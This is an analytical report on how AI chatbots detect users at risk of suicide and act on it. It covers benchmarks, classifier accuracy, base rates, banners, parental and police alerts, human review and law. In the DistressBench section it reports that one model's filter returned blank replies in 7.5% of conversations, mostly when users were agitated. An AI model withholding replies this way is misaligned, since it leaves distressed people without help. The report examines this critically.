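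The scoring guide also rates failing to respond to a sign of risk as "high potential for harm", and seeing risk where there is none as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". The second rating seems right when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary question, but it would be wrong for a system that contacts a parent.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run for the data company Scale AI. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and specified what a good reply to each should contain. The researchers scored 25 models. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, the best met 93%, and the weakest met 20%.

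In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, its final reply still missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. For the strongest model, the figure was 15.9%.

In most of the recognised crises counted in the 35.3%, the chatbot still offered some route to human help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete cases and found such an offer in 94.5% of them, although sometimes only in an earlier reply. The other 5.5% contained none. Multiplying 35.3% by 5.5% suggests that about 2% of recognised crises ended without any route to help. The remaining shortfall consists mostly of generic or incomplete advice.

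Clinicians agreed less about recognition than about any other part of the reply, because no one had decided whether a chatbot must name the user's distress or can show understanding in another way. A tactful reply could therefore fail a recognition criterion even though the model had detected the danger.

One model in the test had a filter that returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. The filter seems to have reacted more to anger than to risk of suicide. A benchmark that rewards refusals would have counted every blank reply as a success.

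Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, published a still larger test in August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants released since May 2024. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and were much better than older ones at connecting users with human support. They still had trouble with ambiguous requests, such as creative writing that might be about the user's own suicide.

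Most evaluators test a model through its developer interface, which can behave differently from the app that consumers use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Transluce found that, apart from the resource banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps. The banners are the main protection the apps add, and tests through the developer interface leave them out. A chatbot could do well on such a test while its crisis classifier worked badly, or the reverse.

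### A banner that came and went

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, examined the health version of ChatGPT, including its crisis banners, a month after its launch. The researchers took 60 medical cases written by clinicians and varied details such as the patient's sex or a relative's opinion, producing 960 responses. Most of the cases did not involve suicide. In those that did, the banners appeared unpredictably, and they were more common for some vaguer disclosures than for more specific and more worrying ones.

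Co-author Girish Nadkarni gave Fox News the example of a 27-year-old patient who described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared every time, but it stopped appearing when the researchers added reassuring medical information that did not make the patient any safer.

The calculations so far have treated sensitivity as a fixed property of a classifier. In this example it was 100% for one version of a message and zero for another. If half of users wrote one version and half wrote the other, the company could truthfully report a sensitivity of 50%, which would be wrong for both groups. A low base rate does not cause this kind of failure, and changing the threshold may not fix it; the classifier has to learn which details of a message are irrelevant.

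OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company updates the model continuously, according to Pulse, a publication for British doctors. The first point is fair in that cases written by physicians cannot show how often real users meet the problem, but it does not explain why the banner disappeared. Updates may have fixed the fault, but they can also introduce new ones, which is a reason to repeat such tests after each major change.

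### Other languages

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that none included a cross-cultural evaluation. The models tested are now several generations old, but the gap in language coverage is harder to dismiss because chatbots serve people in dozens of languages with one set of safeguards.

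Some evidence comes from phone calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline, where detecting risk is similar to detecting it in chatbot conversations. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of calls in Levantine Arabic, with names removed. Operators had asked callers standard questions about suicidal thoughts, and the researchers labelled a call high-risk if the caller had reported a method, an intent to act or a plan.

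Researchers tested two language models on 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. One model, built mainly for Arabic, read the original transcripts, and the other, a general-purpose model, read English translations. Before any training on such calls, the Arabic model found none of the 18 high-risk calls and the general-purpose model found 11. After training, the Arabic model found 12, with three false alarms, and the general-purpose model found 16, with six false alarms.

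The trained models' results are too close, on so few calls, to show that translation is better. But the Arabic model failed completely before training. A company that prompts a general model to look for suicide risk, without training it, may therefore find that it works acceptably in one language and fails completely in another, so the company has to measure accuracy in each language separately.

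Ma and colleagues also trained models to detect milder signs, namely a wish to be dead or suicidal thoughts without a method or plan. These were harder to detect, even though they were more common in the sample. People state plans fairly directly, but passive thoughts sound much like the general distress common in helpline conversations.

### Risk that builds up over many messages

Short tests can miss problems that appear only in long conversations. The models in *DistressBench* scored 74% on single exchanges and 69% on conversations of about three turns, though the longer conversations may simply have been harder. In a separate exercise by Rein and colleagues, people trained to provoke failures held 20 conversations with one model, each about 40 exchanges long. The model broke at least one safety rule in 18 of them.

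OpenAI tries to address the most scattered warning signs with safety summaries, short notes that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation to another. In May 2026, the company reported that its latest changes had improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. Both results come from internal tests on deliberately difficult cases.

The reported improvements are encouraging, but the percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also did not publish a sensitivity or false positive rate.

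It did check whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. But such a test would barely detect unnecessary warnings that affect one user in a thousand. At that rate, a service with a billion weekly users would give unnecessary warnings to a million people.

Summaries can also carry mistakes into later conversations. If a summary wrongly records that a novelist is suicidal, later conversations about the novel will look more alarming than they should. The company's graders gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but an average does not show how many contained a serious error. The company keeps the summaries for only a limited time, which should at least stop such errors from lasting indefinitely.

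### Why a test full of crises cannot give a PPV

Real cases are far more common in published test sets than in ordinary chatbot traffic. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists nine suicide-detection datasets drawn from social media posts and group chats. Depending on the dataset, between 7% and 48% of the items show suicidal thoughts, behaviour or attempts. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of 87% at the bottom of that range and 99% at the top, compared with 12% at a base rate of 0.15%.

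The same conversion works for the studies above that published full counts:

| Detector | Real cases in the test | LR+ | PPV in the test | PPV at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash audit judge | 1% | 119 | 55% | 15% |
| Arabic calls, original text | 30% | 9.3 | 80% | 1.4% |
| Arabic calls, English translation | 30% | 6.2 | 73% | 0.9% |

The helpline models have a far lower LR+ than the Ash judge, even though their PPVs in the tests are higher. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because every caller to a suicide helpline is likely to be distressed, and telling distressed callers apart is harder than telling them from people making everyday requests, such as for recipes.

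The calculation is impossible on DistressBench because all 718 conversations involve a user in distress. The test therefore has no ordinary conversations in which a model could raise a false alarm.

Correcting for the base rate is not enough if the test cases are unusual. *SuiChat-CN* contains 13,312 excerpts from Chinese group chats devoted to suicide. Wang and colleagues selected the excerpts by searching for warning words, so even the non-cases are unusual. They also discarded excerpts on which their annotators could not agree. The experiment with five prompts suggests that detectors make most of their mistakes on such cases, so leaving them out makes a test easier than real use.

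The choice of test messages can also make a test harder than live use. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a program that finds crisis messages for a large telehealth provider. Its PPV was 35% on a test set of 481 messages and 66% on 102,471 messages from a month of live use, with almost the same sensitivity. The most likely explanation is that the test set held an unusual number of borderline messages, while most live ones were routine and easy to dismiss. The test result alone could not have shown whether PPV would be higher or lower in live use.

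*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in work at Microsoft on detecting risky behaviour by the chatbot itself. The system uses a filter that needs little compute to select which replies a more thorough model should check. The filter selected 27% of the items in the researchers' own test set, but only 3% in a public collection of real conversations. The researchers state that a dataset designed to contain many examples of a behaviour cannot show how common that behaviour is. They also point out that checking only the flagged replies in real conversations can show how many flags are correct, but not how many cases the detector misses.

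### What a company would have to publish

A company can therefore estimate its PPV by having clinicians read a random sample of its flags. It does not need to find every missed case or know its base rate. With a sample of 400 flags, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. For a company whose staff already review flagged conversations, this is a modest amount of extra work.

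For outsiders to interpret the result, the company would have to publish:

- what it counts as a real case, and whether it counts messages, conversations or users per week
- how many of these it checked in the period, and how many it flagged
- how many flags clinicians reviewed, how they chose them, how many they confirmed and how often they agreed
- which version of the classifier and which threshold it used.

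These figures also give a close estimate of the false positive rate. If a company checks one million users, flags 11,335 and finds that 12% of the flags are correct, it has wrongly flagged about 10,000 users, or 1% of those checked. Separate results for each language and age group would matter as much as the overall figure, because a detector can perform well on average and still fail in Arabic.

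Sensitivity is harder to measure, because a random sample of unflagged conversations contains very few missed cases. A better method is to read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. The Ash audit did something similar when its clinicians reviewed conversations that only one or two of the four judge runs had flagged. Suppose a classifier misses 150 cases among a million users, and 100 of them are among the 10,000 users with the highest unflagged scores. A random sample of 1,000 of those 10,000 users would include about ten real cases, enough for a rough estimate. The other 50 cases, with low scores, would still be almost impossible to find, so the company should also publish how many conversations it read in each range of scores.

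Privacy is an obstacle to checking unflagged conversations, because it means reading the private messages of people who gave no sign of needing help. The Ash researchers limited their audit to users who had consented. A company could do the same and publish only totals. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given Transluce anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, and some of it is now in a public dataset.

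None of OpenAI's figures on its base rate, expert agreement or safety summaries gives the share of its flags that are correct, known as the positive predictive value (PPV). If chatbot operators published their PPV, readers could multiply it by the annual referral counts that California requires to estimate how many referrals followed a real sign of risk.

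## What happens after an alarm?

A flag helps only if the company acts on it. If the person who lost their job writes that their family would be better off without them, Claude may show a banner and ChatGPT may message a friend. If the writer is a teenager, ChatGPT or Meta AI may message a parent. Accuracy matters more when a company involves more people, so every design that contacts someone other than the user has a person review the flag first.

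### A banner the user can close

Claude's banner is the least intrusive design because only the user sees it. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, using or ignoring the banner's resources doesn't affect the user's account. Besides helplines, the banner can offer a safety plan tool from the nonprofit Koko. The tool takes about five minutes and doesn't require an account. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to Koko or the helplines.

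Anthropic says it prefers false alarms to misses and would "rather offer support when it's not needed". That makes sense for a banner, which takes a second to close. Anthropic also limits the nuisance by not showing the banner again for about two hours, so a novelist who sets off a dozen false alarms in an afternoon would see only two or three banners. But someone who closes the banner and gets worse over the next hour won't see another one, and has to rely on Claude to mention help in its replies.

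In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. Anthropic gave no error rates for the classifier that triggers the banner.

### A friend chosen in advance

Trusted Contact, the ChatGPT feature for adults, lets a user choose one other person, who must accept an invitation within a week. If OpenAI's monitoring systems later flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If the reviewers see a possible serious safety concern, the contact receives a short message that suicide or self-harm came up in a worrying way, with a request to check in with the user. The message includes no transcript or other chat details.

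According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to a reviewer only after the user has been notified. This is fair to users, who learn what may happen while they can still call the friend themselves. But it also means that reviewers can protect only the friend from false alarms, because the user sees a warning every time the classifier raises one.

An hour is fast for human review, but it can take up most of a suicidal crisis. In the study that questioned people every ten minutes, periods of severe suicidal desire lasted an estimated 1.4 hours on average, so many would be nearly over by the time a friend read the message. OpenAI warns on its help page that the feature is not an emergency service and that users should not rely on it alone.

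ChatGPT's crisis feature also helps only people who set it up beforehand. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that the setup may be challenging for someone in crisis. A person who first finds the feature during a crisis gets no benefit until the friend accepts.

### A message to a parent

Teenagers have less say over who is notified. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or push alert. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that parents cannot read the conversations and receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

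The health conference organiser HLTH (2025) reported that OpenAI would rather alert parents unnecessarily than miss an emergency. The alerts were expected to be slow at launch, arriving hours after a flag, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it automatically turns on for users it believes are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It also added alerts about eating disorders. Parents still have to link accounts to receive any alert.

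The sources here include only one outside test of these alerts, the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

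Two alerts in 450 prompts do not mean that the sensitivity is 0.4%, because each account sent many prompts and some may not have called for an alert. The new accounts are more informative. If there were 13 independent accounts, no alerts would put the true alert rate for such accounts below about 21%, with 95% confidence. The test cannot show whether the classifier missed the conversations or the reviewers read them and correctly decided that nobody was in danger.

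The institute suspects that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on how severe a teenager's messages are. Waiting for a longer record would reduce false alarms, since a single dark remark is weak evidence, but it would miss a teenager who opens an account and states a suicide plan the same evening.

Meta introduced similar alerts in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, in teenagers' chats with Meta AI. A person reviews every flagged chat, and if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the alert does not quote the teenager's message.

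Meta also alerts parents when teens repeatedly search Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms, and in October it extended those alerts to Facebook (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*). Searches carry less context than a conversation, so requiring several is a reasonable way to limit false alarms.

### Calling the police

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats against other people to law enforcement but was not referring self-harm cases, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. Its April 2026 policy also reserves police notification for an imminent and credible risk to others. An adult who writes about suicide gets crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help.

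Teenagers are a partial exception. HLTH reported in 2025 that OpenAI was developing a way to contact police or emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it could not reach the parents. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also mentions sharing information that "emergency responders" need.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any concerned suicide. Most probably concerned threats to others, since the announcement was about violence.

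Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a chat with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. Meta did not report how many of those people were in danger when responders arrived. That figure might not apply to chats anyway, because people write differently for friends than for a chatbot.

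Anthropic leaves it to people outside the company to decide whether to alert anyone else. According to its help page, helplines generally keep conversations confidential but may contact someone else if a responder believes there is an immediate and serious risk. By then, the user has chosen to contact the helpline and has talked with a trained person.

| Design | Who hears about the flag | Human review first | Who turns it on |
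|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's banner | The user | No | Anthropic, for everyone |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | The user, then a chosen adult | Yes, before the adult hears | The user and the contact |
| ChatGPT parental alerts | A parent | Yes | Parent and teenager, by linking accounts |
| Meta AI parental alerts | A parent | Yes | Parent, through Instagram supervision |
| Meta AI emergency contact (in development) | Emergency services | Not stated | Not stated |

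None of the companies' descriptions of these designs gives a sensitivity, false positive rate or positive predictive value (PPV). Before its test, the Youth AI Safety Institute listed what was still unknown about ChatGPT in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*. This included how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send an alert when it should have.

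### The reviewer as a second test

Without published error rates, arithmetic is the best guide to how much human review can help. The earlier classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1,350 real cases and 9,985 other people per million users. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and correctly dismiss 90% of the false alarms. They would approve 1,215 correct alerts and about 999 false ones, raising the PPV from 11.9% to about 55%.

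In terms of odds, the reviewers' positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 9 turns 1 to 7.4 into about 1.2 to 1.

But the reviewers also dismiss 135 people in crisis, in addition to the 150 the classifier missed, so total sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. Even perfect reviewers couldn't raise it above 90%, because they never see the conversations the classifier didn't flag.

A company can shift this balance through its instructions to reviewers. The accuracy figures below are invented, but they show how much the instructions matter:

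| Instruction to reviewers | Reviewers' sensitivity / specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV | Total sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 90% |
| Weigh both errors equally | 90% / 90% | 1,215 | 999 | 55% | 81% |
| Alert when in doubt | 98% / 70% | 1,323 | 2,996 | 31% | 88% |
| Alert only when sure | 70% / 98% | 945 | 200 | 83% | 63% |

Meta has chosen to alert when in doubt. In this example, that reaches 108 more people in crisis than weighing missed crises and false alerts equally, but sends about 2,000 more false alerts. Whether that is a good trade depends on how false alerts affect families.

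Trusted Contact warns users before the review and messages their contacts after it, so a larger share of the users' warnings are false alarms. Per million enrolled users, 11,335 would see a warning that ChatGPT may notify their contact, and 12% of those warnings would be correct. About 2,200 contacts would then receive a message, and 55% of those messages would be correct.

#### When reviewers repeat the classifier's mistakes

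These results assume that the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's, which is optimistic because both read the same words. The false alarms that reach a reviewer are the conversations that looked most like a crisis, such as the novelist's chapter. If reviewers still confirmed 90% of the real cases but also confirmed 30% of the false alarms instead of 10%, the PPV would be 29%.

Reviewers help more when they have information the classifier lacked. In its policy on violence, OpenAI says that reviewers consider surrounding conversations and behaviour over time. If reviewers for self-harm do the same, they might notice that a character in the flagged chat has appeared in forty earlier chats about a novel.

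Trusted Contact is for serious safety concerns, so the cases it targets may also be rarer than the example assumes. If only a tenth of the example's 1,500 real cases per million users were that serious, there would be 150. With the same accuracy at both steps, the PPV after review would be about 11%, so nearly nine in ten messages to contacts would be false alarms.

#### How many reviewers would it take?

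ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. Across a billion users, the example classifier would raise about 11.3 million flags a week. If each flag took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 24,000 full-time reviewers. If OpenAI reviewed flags only for users who had opted in by naming a contact, and 1% did so, there would be about 113,000 flags a week, enough work for about 240 reviewers.

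OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact reviewers as "a small team", so either few people have enrolled or the classifier flags far fewer than 1% of enrolled users. A high threshold would keep the reviewers' workload manageable, but the system would miss more people in crisis. A high threshold could also help explain why the testers' new teenage accounts produced no alerts, though OpenAI has not published its threshold.

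### What clinicians found when they called

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a system for Sona, a mental health chatbot, in which clinicians asked users questions, which a reviewer who only reads a transcript can't do. The study covered two groups of American adults recruited online. Every participant answered the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm, and any answer above "not at all" sent an alert to a team of counsellors. Anyone who triggered an alert immediately saw crisis resources and a message that someone would be in touch.

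A counsellor then phoned and asked the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, a short set covering recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the person answered yes to any of the first four, the counsellor asked a fifth question, whether they were having thoughts of killing themselves right now. A yes counted as an acute result. Where appropriate, the counsellor then did a fuller assessment and made a safety plan.

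In the first phase, in April 2026, 81 of 624 participants (13%) triggered an alert. The counsellors first tried to reach them after 11 minutes on average, but got through to only 25. Of the 22 who agreed to answer the questions, seven screened positive, none of them acute. Two of those seven had no current suicidal thoughts and screened positive because of a past attempt.

The second phase, in July, added a detector for conversations. After each chat ended, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, read the transcript and sent an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. It could use notes from earlier chats as context, but it needed evidence in the current one. The researchers also admitted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so that there would be enough disclosures to study. The results over 30 days were:

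| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the first questionnaire | 650 |
| Triggered at least one alert | 172 |
| Responded to a counsellor | 73 |
| Completed the screening questions | 53 |
| Made a safety plan | 15 |
| Needed a request to emergency services | 1 |

The 172 people triggered 284 alerts, 234 from questionnaires that asked everyone directly and 50 from monitoring what people chose to write in conversations. Conversation alerts led to a completed screening more often (21 of 50, or 42%) than questionnaire alerts did (50 of 234, or 21%), but some people triggered several alerts and may not have needed a new screening each time.

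#### Quick to call, hard to reach

In the second phase, counsellors began outreach after an average of 11.5 minutes, and within seven minutes half the time, but the researchers could calculate this for only 91 of the 284 alerts. The team worked five days a week. Only three questionnaire alerts arrived at the weekend, because the study scheduled questionnaires for staffed hours, but eight of the 50 conversation alerts did. A company that schedules its questions this way could still get weekend alerts from conversations, because it can't control when people bring up suicide.

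The larger problem was that most people did not respond. Even after the team added text messages, it reached only 42% of those who triggered an alert, up from 31% in the first phase. Of 98 successful contacts, 58 were by phone, 28 by text and five by email; the method for the other seven was not recorded. Texting may explain part of the increase, but the second group also had more symptoms and more time to trigger repeated alerts.

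In the second phase, 55 of the 99 people who never responded to a counsellor kept talking to Sona after the day of their first alert, and they had 546 further conversations. The chatbot still had a chance to ask them how they were, though their continued use doesn't mean they were safe. Glasner and colleagues suggest testing prompts or screening questions from the chatbot for people whom counsellors can't reach.

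#### How many alerts were right?

Counsellors completed 71 screenings in the second phase. Thirty were negative, 40 were positive but not acute, and one was acute, meaning the person had suicidal thoughts at the time of the call. The PPV among these alerts was therefore 58% for any positive screening and 1.4% for an acute one.

The 30 negative results weren't all false alarms. The PHQ-9 question also covers passive thoughts over the previous two weeks. Those thoughts may have passed by the time of the call, and some people may not want to admit such thoughts to a stranger on the phone. The 1.4% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 7.6%, and nobody knows how people who didn't respond would have answered.

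The one acute case escalated slowly. The participant triggered an alert at the start of the study and did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later, they triggered another alert and replied by text that they were having suicidal thoughts and had made concrete plans. They declined a safety plan, and the counsellor could not reach their emergency contact. The counsellor asked the county's crisis service for a welfare check, and police visited the participant, who denied any suicidal intent and did not go to hospital.

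Across both phases, 365 alerts led to this one request for emergency help. If Sona had called emergency services after every alert, it would have made hundreds of calls about people whom a conversation could have helped instead, or who needed no help. Most of the people counsellors reached were already in treatment, 72% in the first phase and at least 60% in the second. Glasner and colleagues suggest that contacting these people's therapists might often be better than contacting emergency services.

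#### The detector and the study's limits

The researchers also tested the conversation detector on a public set of dialogues labelled by four clinical experts. It flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and two of the 309 without, for a specificity of 99.4% and an LR+ of about 155. At a base rate of 0.15%, its PPV would be about 19%, with a range of 6% to 43% across the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity.

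Even this may be too favourable, because the 309 comparison dialogues excluded any with weaker warning signs, and a detector is most likely to raise false alarms on ambiguous conversations. Clinicians found no missed cases in the study's own conversations, but they checked only participants who had already triggered an alert by one route or the other. The share of suicidal conversations that the detector missed among all users is therefore unknown.

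Seven participants whom the counsellors had contacted gave interviews. They generally appreciated the contact, and one said it was good to feel that people were concerned. But it surprised several of them, including some who remembered reading that a clinician might call. One was uncomfortable giving an emergency contact's number to someone who had phoned unexpectedly. The interviews did not include people who never answered the phone, some of whom may have been avoiding the call.

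The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts. Its participants were mostly employed, and they knew in advance that certain answers could lead to a call, which may have made some of them less open. The study does show that a small service can respond to alerts within minutes, but most of the people who triggered alerts still went unassessed.

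### What the law requires

Glasner and colleagues point out that no established best-practice standards exist for how generative chatbots should respond to a crisis. California and New York have set minimum duties, but only for companion chatbots, which are designed or able to sustain something like a relationship with the user. Whether a general-purpose assistant counts as one depends on each law's definition and on how the product behaves.

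New York's law, in force since November 2025, explicitly requires an operator to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what a user writes. The operator must then refer that user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 mainly targets what the chatbot writes, but the protocol it requires must also refer users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. In practice, this requires some form of detection, though the chatbot's own model could do it without a separate classifier. People harmed by a violation can sue.

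From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to send their annual count of referrals to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, with a description of their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't require them to report how many referrals were correct or how many cases they missed.

Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum false positive rate, and neither requires human review or contact with a relative or emergency services. A helpline banner can satisfy the duty to refer, even if most people who see it are not suicidal. An operator risks a penalty or a lawsuit if it misses a suicidal user, but very little if it shows an unnecessary banner, so both laws encourage a low threshold. A low threshold is reasonable for a banner, but if an operator used the same flags to alert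 parents, most of the alerts could be wrong without the operator breaking either law's crisis rules.

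## What does a false alarm cost?

A false alarm does little harm if it shows a novelist an unneeded banner, and much more if it sends police to the novelist's door. To decide whether a flag is reliable enough to act on, a company has to compare the harm of acting on a wrong flag, C, with the benefit of acting on a correct one, B.

If *p* is the probability that the flag is right, acting does *p* × B of good on average and (1 − *p*) × C of harm. Acting is worthwhile when the good exceeds the harm, which happens when:

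*p* > C ÷ (C + B)

Let B be the benefit of acting correctly and C the harm of acting mistakenly. Acting does more good than harm on average when the probability of a crisis is above C ÷ (B + C). This threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, if B is twenty times C, 50% if they are equal, and 75% if C is three times B.

This is another form of the net-benefit calculation. Accepting 99 unneeded interventions to reach one person who needs help means setting the risk threshold for intervening at 1%. Health economists have used thresholds this low. Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe a modelling study of OxMIS, a tool that estimates suicide risk in people with severe mental illness. In the model, giving extra care to English patients with a risk above 1% saved money and slightly improved health compared with usual care.

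The rule applies to each flag, whereas positive predictive value (PPV) is an average over all flags. A classifier with a PPV of 55% meets a 50% minimum on average, but the flags that barely passed its threshold may be right one time in ten. The company should set the threshold so that even flags that barely pass it meet the minimum.

### What is a correct alarm worth?

B is only the difference the action makes, so it is less than the value of a life. Most people in a suicidal crisis would survive without the action, and the action does not prevent every death.

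Consider the outpatients who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day, 0.19% of whom died by suicide within two years. Suppose a company regards one death as 100,000 times as bad as one mistaken message to a parent. The bar for sending the message then depends on how many of those deaths it would prevent:

| Share of the deaths prevented | B ÷ C | Bar for acting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 5% |
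| 1% | 1.9 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 84% |
| None | 0 | Never act |

The example leaves out prevented attempts and relieved distress, and counting them would lower the bars. The figure of 100,000 is a value judgement that reasonable people could dispute. The share of deaths the action prevents is a matter of fact, but nobody knows it for any chatbot alert.

B can also be negative, if the action harms people who really are in danger. In that case, no classifier is accurate enough to justify the action. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* similarly notes that net benefit can show that an intervention isn't worth offering to any patient.

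### Twenty false alarms for one miss

One team was open about the ratio it chose. The telehealth program mentioned earlier, Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1), looks for suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence in messages that patients send to the American company Cerebral. Every ten minutes, it posts flagged messages to a channel where crisis specialists review them.

According to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, the developers asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review by hand to avoid missing one real crisis. After discussion, the group settled on 20. The developers converted this to a risk threshold of 4.8%, using a formula from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019).

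CMD-1's developers used a lower cutoff, a score of 1%. The formula assumes that a score of 5% means a 5% chance of a crisis, but CMD-1's scores were not that accurate. About a third of the messages it was trained on were crises, compared with about one in 180 in live use. The developers therefore searched their own data for the cutoff with the lowest total cost.

In October 2022, CMD-1 caught 97.5% of the crisis messages. Its positive predictive value was 66%, or about one false alarm for every two real crises it flagged, far fewer than the team had said it would tolerate. On a typical day, specialists triaged half of the flagged messages within 8 to 13 minutes of the patient sending them. Before the system existed, responses to chat messages took more than nine hours on average.

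The gain in speed is too large to be an artefact of comparing a median with an average. The sensitivity is less certain, because the developers counted a miss only if staff later came across the message and recorded it. They also did not measure whether faster triage prevented any attempts or hospital visits, so B remains an assumption.

The more important limit is that C included only a specialist's time, because the survey covered only the work of reviewing. A patient whose message was harmless might never learn that CMD-1 had flagged it. C is much larger for an alert to a parent or a call to the police, so a company can't apply the 20-to-1 ratio to those responses.

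Akshay Swaminathan, who co-led the project, says in Kannan (2024), *Using natural language processing to detect mental health crises*, that a model's cutoff should be chosen by the people who use it, not the people who build it. At Cerebral, the users were the clinical teams. By the same reasoning, teenagers and parents should have a say in the cutoff for parental alerts, since the mistakes harm them.

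### Evidence on each kind of cost

Researchers have measured the costs of the most drastic actions better than those of the mildest:

| After a false alarm | Measured | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Banner | Nothing so far | Users learn to ignore it |
| Refusal to continue | Nothing so far | The user feels abandoned |
| A stranger reads the chat | Nothing so far | Loss of privacy |
| Alert to a parent | Nothing so far | Conflict, punishment, danger in unsafe homes |
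| Police visit | How often helplines request emergency services; police shootings | Trauma and shame |
| Involuntary admission | Deaths, criminal charges and lost earnings in borderline cases | Loss of trust in care |
| Fear of being reported | How many people worry | How many stay silent |

#### Banners and refusals

The benefit of a banner depends on whether it leads to a call and whether the call helps. The evidence that calls help is fairly good. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone helplines, in countries from the United States to Lebanon, and all nine reported less suicidal distress after a call. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) cites a study that found about 11% fewer suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 than expected without 988, the American suicide helpline number introduced in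 2022. Other changes in those years may explain part of the difference.

The number of people who call because of a banner is unknown. Suppose that only one correct banner in a hundred leads to a call that would not otherwise have happened, and that the benefit of such a call is 10,000 times the nuisance of closing an unneeded banner. B is then 100 times C, so banners are worthwhile if more than about 1% of flags are right. The earlier classifier's flags are right 12% of the time, well above that threshold.

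Many unneeded banners could still do some harm. Seyedsalehi and Fazel warn that frequent false alarms may cause "alarm fatigue" among clinicians. Chatbot users might also stop noticing a banner that is usually irrelevant.

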